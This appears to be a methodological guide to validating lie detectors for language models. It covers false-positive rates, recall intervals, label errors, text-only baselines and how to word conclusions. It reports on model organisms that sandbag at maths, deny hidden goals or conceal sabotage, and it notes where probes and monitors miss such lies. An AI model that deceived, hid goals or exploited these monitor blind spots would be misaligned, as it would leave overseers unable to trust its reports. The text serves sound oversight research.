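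The last probe in the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own. It passed all their tests, but they designed its training data to remove these particular cues, and others probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of their tests for specific cues, but its AUROC with a shared prompt was 0.171.

An easier check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* includes one whose only input is how often each token occurs in the question and the reply. It has no information about the model's beliefs, and no statement appears in both the training and test data. Its AUROC on instructed lies still ranged from 0.78 for replies written by Mistral to 0.91 for those written by Gemma. Full access to hidden layers added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on such data is much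 less impressive than it would be if the text classifier scored 0.5.

### Choices made on the test set

Picking the best of several versions by their test scores inflates the winner's score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the test AUROCs of 64 equally good probes vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best would score, on average, nearly 0.05 above the mean. The contour plots in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* show the best of 64 runs on the test set for each combination of resources. The paper states this and also plots averages, which better indicate what an auditor with one probe would get.

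The choice of layer can affect a probe's score more than chance variation between runs. On the seven types of organism, single-layer probes in *Telling FIBS* had median AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of four layers they read. Testing all four and reporting the best can therefore raise the score by up to 0.12 compared with choosing one layer in advance. *Telling FIBS* states that its best layer was chosen on the test data. A tester can avoid inflating the score this way by choosing the layer on separate validation data, as von Klinski and colleagues did for most of their probes.

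If a tester sets the threshold on the test set's own honest items, the results don't show whether the false-positive rate (FPR) would hold on new data. *Telling FIBS* sets its 1% FPR thresholds for agents this way. In a separate test, where a hint pushed models to change their answers to multiple-choice questions, the paper set thresholds on other honest data to target a 5% FPR. Its most flexible probe had an actual FPR between 0% and 7% on most of the larger models, but on two of the smallest models, that probe and another flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers.

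### Wrong labels

Labelling errors in a test set can also make a good detector look worse than it is. Its measured recall falls when it correctly leaves an honest response unflagged but the response was labelled a lie, and its measured FPR rises when it correctly flags a lie that was labelled honest.

Cooney and colleagues checked part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest responses from several models. In this part, models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects correctly in a neutral context, then choose a different answer when the user mentions a harmful purpose. A model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests reviewed the samples from Llama 3.3 70B and disagreed with 34% of the lie labels, as well as the 13% of honest labels mentioned earlier.

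If the reviewer was right every time, 34% of the responses labelled as lies are honest and 13% of those labelled honest are lies. A detector that perfectly separated real lies from honest responses would then have a measured AUROC of only about 0.77. Its measured recall at a 1% FPR would be about 5% if the mislabelled lies scored like the other lies, because they would count as false alarms and push the threshold up. Label errors can therefore reduce measured recall at a low FPR much more than they reduce AUROC.

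The share of wrong lie labels is probably smaller than the reviewer's findings suggest, because the reviewer checked the official answers, and a wrong official answer doesn't necessarily make the lie label wrong. A model that consistently gives one answer in a neutral context and another under pressure has still contradicted itself. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much the disputed labels affect results. But the same material produced some of the worst transfer results in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, with AUROCs of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, and faulty labels may be part of the reason.

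When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their data with full information about how each response was produced, about 25% of the labels changed. Many responses had originally been labeled as lies simply because the model changed its answer after a user's hint, although models sometimes change their answers at random.

It is harder to check what a model believes than whether its answer is correct. In *Telling FIBS*, the probe caught only 5% of lies from the model organism that deliberately fails at maths. The researchers suspect that the organism doesn't believe it has this goal when asked about it directly, in which case its denial isn't a lie. After they added an earlier turn in which it answered a maths question wrongly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the extra turn also gave the probe evidence in the conversation that contradicted the denial.

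A tester can estimate the effect of wrong labels by extending the blind review described for control data to random samples of both the lies and the honest responses, then reporting recall and FPR with and without the disputed items. The reviewers should use evidence that the detector doesn't use. Otherwise the labels will be biased in its favour, as they were for the judge that read the chain of thought.

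### The shortage of clear examples

Smith and colleagues give three reasons why confidently labelled examples of strategic deception are scarce. One is that strategic deception is hard to distinguish from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could check whether the dog behaves differently when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To show that a model is deceiving strategically, an experimenter would have to change what it believes about its listener and observe whether its behaviour changes to match.

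The other two came up earlier in connection with role-play: a model may be playing a character, and a prompt may change what it believes. Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems:

- looking for statements the model believes false, whatever its intent
- taking labels from the chain of thought
- training model organisms
- collecting cases from real use
- hoping that detectors trained on simple cases will work on complex ones

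They think these are worth pursuing but probably insufficient.

Most tests of lie detectors take the first approach, which removes the need to prove intent but still requires proof of belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They tested their own organisms more thoroughly. For example, those with a hidden belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of new tasks where it was relevant, depending on the base model.

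Labeling lies for a test set is also circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a method that reveals the belief, and such a method is already a kind of lie detector. The test set therefore leaves out lies that no current method can expose, so measured recall may be too high even if every label is correct.

### Comparing and rejecting detectors

Constructed datasets are still useful for comparing detectors. Cooney and colleagues regard their trivia set mainly as a tool for such comparisons and for improving detectors during development. If every detector scores the same lies and honest responses, with thresholds set the same way, some of the dataset's flaws will affect them all alike.

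The ranking of detectors can still change from one kind of lie to another. Of the three detectors in the earlier table, the "did you lie?" probe had the lowest median balanced accuracy on prompted lies, 0.81 against 0.85 for the other two. On the trained organisms it had the highest, 0.65 against 0.52 and 0.50. A developer who kept only the best detector on prompted lies would have rejected the best one for trained lies. A lead across several kinds of lie, caused in different ways, is a much better reason to choose a detector than a lead on one kind.

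It is safer to use these sets to reject detectors than to approve them. If the labels are sound and a detector misses most of the lies a model tells when instructed to lie, it is unlikely to be a good general monitor for subtler lies. The judge's results on models that don't write out their reasoning are enough to rule it out as the only monitor for those models, even without examples of real lies. However, a specialised detector needs a test that matches its purpose. For example, failing to catch lies about trivia is a weak reason to reject a detector built to detect when a coding agent conceals sabotage.

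## Writing and judging a validation report

A validation report should let readers work out how a detector would perform in their own setting, so it needs raw counts as well as summary scores. Medicine has a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, STARD 2015. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* describes it as covering the definitions of the test and the reference standard, the timing, and the flow of patients through the study. Reporting is looser in AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

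### What the report contains

The table below is a complete report for an invented probe. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of a lie | A statement that contradicts the model's answer to the same question in neutral terms; role-play that the user asked for counts as honest |
| Alarm unit | One response, scored by the average over its tokens |
| Control data | 3,000 responses from March traffic, chosen at random, one per user |
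| Threshold rule | The 21st-highest control score, certified for a 1% FPR at 95% confidence |
| FPR on fresh data | 35 of 5,000 honest responses from April: 0.70% (0.49% to 0.97%) |
| Recall, instructed factual lies | 48 of 50: 96% (86% to 99.5%) |
| Recall, false sales claims | 45 of 50: 90% (78% to 97%) |
| Recall, false claims to have finished a task | 37 of 50: 74% (60% to 85%) |
| Recall, denials of a hidden goal | 0 of 50: 0% (0% to 7%) |
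| Recall, all 200 lies | 130 of 200: 65% (58% to 72%) |
| AUROC | 0.87 |
| Recall at two other saved thresholds | 44% at a measured FPR of 0.04%; 74% at 4.2% |
| Precision if 1% of responses are lies | 48% (38% to 60%) |
| Precision if 0.1% are lies | 8.5% (6% to 13%) |
| Precision if 0.01% are lies | 0.9% (0.6% to 1.4%) |
| Simple baseline | A judge model that reads only the text: 104 of 200 lies, 52% (45% to 59%), at the same measured FPR |

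By design, 20 of the 3,000 control responses (0.67%) exceed the threshold. The fresh data give nearly the same rate, so there is no sign that honest scores rose between March and April. Recall at three FPRs shows how much recall the detector would gain or lose if an operator moved the threshold.

The tester should also report how many responses they threw out and why. Discarding unclear cases can favour one detector. For example, Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were evident from the model's reasoning, which favoured the judge.

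### Intervals for recall

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 7 of 37 runs at the 1% threshold, a recall of 18.9%. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from about 8% to 35%, so the data are compatible with a true recall anywhere in that range. If the true recall were 8%, the probe would catch seven or more runs about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 35%, the probe would catch seven or fewer about 2.5% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same interval to bound how often a model gives harmful answers. In Python, SciPy computes it with `binomtest(7, 37).proportion_ci()`.

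The usual 95% confidence interval, recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for samples this small. For the hidden-goal denials in the example, where the probe caught 0 of 50, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies with certainty that recall is exactly 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 items, this formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by randomly resampling the data many times, were also unreliable.

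Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The interval of 9% to 34% given earlier for the *AgentDecept* probe used Wilson's method, though the choice makes little difference here. The exact interval is conservative, which suits a report that people may use to approve a monitor.

Distinguishing 70% recall from 80% requires more lies than many test sets contain. The sample sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

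| Question | Lies needed |
|---|---|
| Does one detector, whose true recall is 80%, beat a fixed standard of 70%? | About 160 |
| Do two detectors differ, if each scores its own set of lies? | About 290 each |
| Do two detectors differ, if both score the same lies and disagree on 20% of them? | About 155 |

With only 50 lies of each type, the tester can show that the invented probe catches most sales lies and hardly any hidden-goal denials, but can't estimate its recall on either type to within a few percentage points.

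These intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels, which are a particular concern when a judge model decides which responses are lies. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings, and that the problem is sometimes worst when the judge agrees closely with people. The recommended remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a small random sample to estimate the judge's bias and correct the result. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

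### A range for precision

Precision rises with the ratio of recall to FPR, so its lowest plausible value combines the lowest recall with the highest FPR. For the invented probe, these are 58% and 0.97%, a ratio of about 60. The highest value combines 72% recall with a 0.49% FPR, a ratio of about 147. If 0.1% of responses are lies, the odds that a response is a lie are 1 to 999 before any alarm. Multiplying these odds by each ratio gives 60 to 999 and 147 to 999 after an alarm, so precision is between about 6% and 13%.

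The true precision lies in this range whenever both intervals contain the true values, which happens at least 90% of the time. In practice the range contains the true precision more often than that, because the two errors are seldom both extreme in the directions that distort precision most. The range covers only sampling error, not uncertainty about the base rate, so the report needs a separate range for each base rate.

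Most of the width of the precision interval comes from the FPR, whose upper limit is twice its lower limit, while the two limits for recall differ by less than a quarter. To sharpen the estimate of precision, a tester should therefore collect more honest responses before collecting more lies. With 20,000 fresh honest responses and the same FPR, the FPR interval would narrow to about 0.59% to 0.83%.

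### How an average hides a blind spot

The invented probe's overall recall of 65% is an average of three fairly good results and a zero, so it doesn't describe the probe's performance on any of the four types. It also depends on the tester's decision to collect 50 lies of each type. Suppose that 85% of the lies told in deployment are denials of a hidden goal and each of the other three types makes up 5%. Overall recall is then 5% × (96% + 90% + 74%) = 13%, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% drops from 8.5% to 1.8%. Readers need the results by type to notice this problem and calculate its effect.

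The probes tested by Moustafa and colleagues are a real example. At the earlier of two layers in Mistral Small, their logistic-regression probe had the following results:

| Kind of lie | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in a game of persuasion | 91% | 0.76 |
| Denials of knowing the user's gender | 8% | 0.40 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 96% | 0.64 |
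| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 1% | 0.14 |
| Average | 49% | 0.49 |

An operator who read only the bottom row might expect the probe to catch about half of all lies, but it catches nearly all of two kinds and almost none of the others. The operator might also conclude from the average AUROC that the probe has no signal, although 0.14 is the reversed signal described earlier.

A report can give an average for convenience, but it should give the lowest result for any type of lie next to it. An operator who knows roughly which lies to expect can weight the types accordingly.

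### What a table without false-positive rates still shows

The 96% in that table is the recall at a score threshold of 0.5, and it is easy to quote out of context. The table gives no false-positive rate, counts or intervals. Moustafa and colleagues were not testing a monitor, so these omissions matter mainly to readers who want to use the probe as one.

Readers can recover some of the missing information from the AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.64 and 96% recall, the earlier bound implies an FPR of at least 1 − 0.64/0.96, or about a third. If one response in 1,000 were a lie, precision at that threshold would be at most 0.3%. The true FPR could be far higher, since the two numbers give no upper limit.

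Other probes on the same lies show that the recall figure mostly reflects where 0.5 happens to fall:

| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 0.5 | Possible FPR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 96% | 33% to 100% |
| Truth2D, which separates truth from negation | 0.64 | 39% | 0% to 59% |
| Mass-mean, the difference between average activations | 0.62 | 0% | 0% to 38% |

The three detectors rank lies above honest responses about equally well. Nothing in the table shows that the first would catch more lies than the third at the same FPR, so its higher recall is not a reason to prefer it. All three are also weak. If scores for lies and honest responses were normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.64 would mean about 3% recall at a 1% FPR.

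The table does support the conclusion that the model contained a usable signal for these lies, even though probes trained on other data failed to find it. The researchers trained a separate probe on half of each dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, and tested it on the other half. It had an AUROC of 1.00 on the first two kinds of lie and 0.94 on the denials of hazardous knowledge. An operator would need labelled examples of the lies in question to build that probe.

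### The same F1 with very different workloads

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models as investigators of employee wrongdoing in a simulated company. Each model reviewed a clean period before any wrongdoing began, then flagged suspicious employees over 51 days, and then gave a verdict on each person it had flagged. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80 on their verdicts, but in the clean period DeepSeek flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees (2.1%) and Llama flagged 39 (81.3%).

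Both models have the same F1 because they reached the same three verdicts. They correctly accused two wrongdoers and wrongly accused a man whose account one of the wrongdoers had broken into. With two true positives, one false positive and no misses, F1 is 2 × 2/(2 × 2 + 1 + 0) = 0.80. But Llama opened 41 investigations to reach those verdicts, while DeepSeek opened three. Flynt concludes that leaderboards should report the false-positive rate alongside F1, and calls Llama's result operationally disqualifying.

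The recommendation is sound, but the comparison is less direct than it looks because the F1 measures final verdicts, while the FPR measures first-stage flags in a different period, so the two models ended up making the same number of false accusations. Llama's extra flags led to 38 unnecessary investigations, which matter a great deal if people carry them out and less if a cheap model does. A report on a lie detector with a second check should therefore give the FPR after each stage.

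The two measures also differ in sample size. The exact intervals for the FPRs are roughly 0.1% to 11% and 67% to 91%, so the models clearly differ in FPR. The F1 depends on only two wrongdoers. Catching both is consistent with a true recall as low as 16%, even if the cases are independent.

### Comparing two detectors

A fair comparison of two detectors' recall requires both to have the same false-positive rate (FPR) on the same honest responses. Certifying both for 1% does not ensure this, because their actual FPRs might be 0.3% and 0.9%. For the comparison only, the tester can adjust each threshold until both detectors flag the same number of fresh honest responses, such as 35 of 5,000, and then compare recall. The performance figures for actual use still come from the saved thresholds.

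Recall gains are harder to interpret when the FPR also rises or falls, as it did in Gao's audit. At a target FPR of 5%, adding activations to visible information raised recall on high-stakes inputs by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43), but the FPR also rose, so some of that gain may come from a looser threshold. On refusals, recall rose by 11 points (8 to 14) while the FPR fell, so this smaller gain is better evidence that activations helped.

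Both detectors should also score the same lies, so that the tester can compare them item by item. Suppose the invented probe and its text-only baseline divide the 200 lies as follows:

| | Baseline caught it | Baseline missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe caught it | 90 | 40 |
| Probe missed it | 14 | 56 |

The difference in recall is (40 − 14)/200, or 13 points. Only the 54 lies on which the detectors disagree affect it. The standard error is √(54 − 26²/200)/200, or 3.6 points, so the 95% interval is about 6 to 20 points. Treating the two recalls as coming from separate sets of lies would give a wider interval, about 3 to 23 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences with their standard errors when a report compares several models.

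The item-by-item table can also show which kinds of lies the baseline catches and the probe misses. If 12 of the 14 lies that only the baseline caught were denials of a hidden goal, an operator might run both the probe and the baseline to catch more of those denials.

As with control data, several responses to the same question do not count as separate evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites work in which standard errors that account for repeated answers were more than three times as large as the usual ones. If the standard error is three times as large, the data are equivalent to only a ninth as many independent items.

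The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all responses to each drawn question, along with both detectors' scores, and computes the difference in recall. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. To include the uncertainty in the thresholds, the tester also redraws the honest conversations each time and resets both thresholds to give the same FPR.

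Bootstrap resampling needs many groups. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and a set of 200 lies built from 20 questions has only 20 groups to resample. For small sets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that represent the grouping or pairing directly, and they provide code.

### Choosing a text-only baseline

A probe needs access to a model's internals, so a tester should compare it with a strong baseline that reads only the text, using a capable model and a good prompt. When Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B whether a response was a lie, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while smaller models did little better than chance. Models also did better when asked about "the assistant" than about themselves.

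Gao adds that the baseline should see everything visible when the probe takes its reading. A judge has an unfair advantage if it reads the whole reply while the probe reads only the prompt, and an unfair disadvantage if it never sees the system prompt. Even if the probe beats a fair baseline, that doesn't prove it has found private information. The model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough reader of the same text, with knowledge of the model, could in principle match the probe.

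Text-only judges can succeed for reasons that won't carry over to other lies. The research group EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B responds to a trivia question with the same words each time, saying it doesn't know the answer. This was a lie for half of the questions, which the model had earlier answered correctly five times out of five, but not for the other half, which it had gotten wrong every time. Three judges still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Using only whether a judge could answer the question itself to predict lies gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. That would not help them detect lies about a hidden goal, which a judge has no way of knowing.

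### Benchmarks and competitions that score at low FPRs

Few public rankings of lie detectors use recall at a low FPR. *AgentDecept* reports recall at FPRs of 1%, 2% and 5%, and *Telling FIBS* reports it at 1% or 2% for several of its tests. In the related field of agent monitoring, SLEIGHT-Bench found that capable monitors reading transcripts still have blind spots at a 1% FPR, according to Gao.

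The largest lie-detection contest so far, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), used other measures. It offered $50,000 in prizes and ranked detectors by their average AUROC over hidden test sets. According to EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, the public leaderboard used balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. Some of the organisers' baselines scored very differently on the two measures. On one model and dataset, a probe had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of 0.635, which means it ranked responses well but its threshold was badly placed.

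Averaging also obscured a large difference between the judge baseline's results on the two validation sets. Its mean AUROC was 0.758, but it scored 0.961 on one set, which EleutherAI considered nearly solved, and about 0.56 on the other.

To switch to recall at 1% FPR, the organisers would have needed more data as well as a new formula. Each dataset had about 400 rows. If half were honest, a 1% FPR would mean two false alarms, and a detector with no false alarms could still have a true FPR of 1.5%. A contest at low FPRs would need a separate set of several thousand ordinary responses, which every entry would have to score within the time limit.

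### Wording the conclusion

Gao sorts conclusions about activation monitors into three levels, each requiring more evidence than the last. The wordings suggested here adapt these levels to lie detection.

| Gao's level | Evidence required | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Representation accessibility | A frozen probe ranks new examples well | "The activations contain a signal that separates these lies from these honest responses." |
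| Restricted predictive value | The probe also beats a strong baseline that has the same visible information, with an interval that allows for grouped data | "The probe improves on this text-only baseline for these lies." |
| Alarm-policy validity | The tester also fixes the alarm unit and threshold, measures the FPR on new data, tests enough lies, checks for changes in traffic and states the costs | "At this threshold, on traffic like this, the detector catches this share of these lies at this FPR." |

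None of the four monitors Gao tested reached the top level. The monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals reached the middle level, and those for planted instructions and task failure stayed at the lowest. The planted-instruction test had 38 positive cases, but the plan required at least 40. Gao reported the shortfall instead of adding cases after seeing the results. Gao treats whether acting on alarms prevents harm as a separate question, since even an accurate alarm may come too late or lead to the wrong response.

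By these standards, the results from Moustafa and colleagues support a claim at the lowest level. The invented probe reaches the middle level on its 200 lies. It could have reached the top level for some uses if the tester had fixed a minimum number of lies in advance and stated how much harm false alarms and misses cause. The conclusion might then read: "On traffic like April's, this threshold flags between 0.5% and 1% of honest responses. It catches most instructed factual lies, false sales claims and false claims to have finished a task. It caught none of 50 denials of a hidden goal, so operators should not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a model has no such goal."
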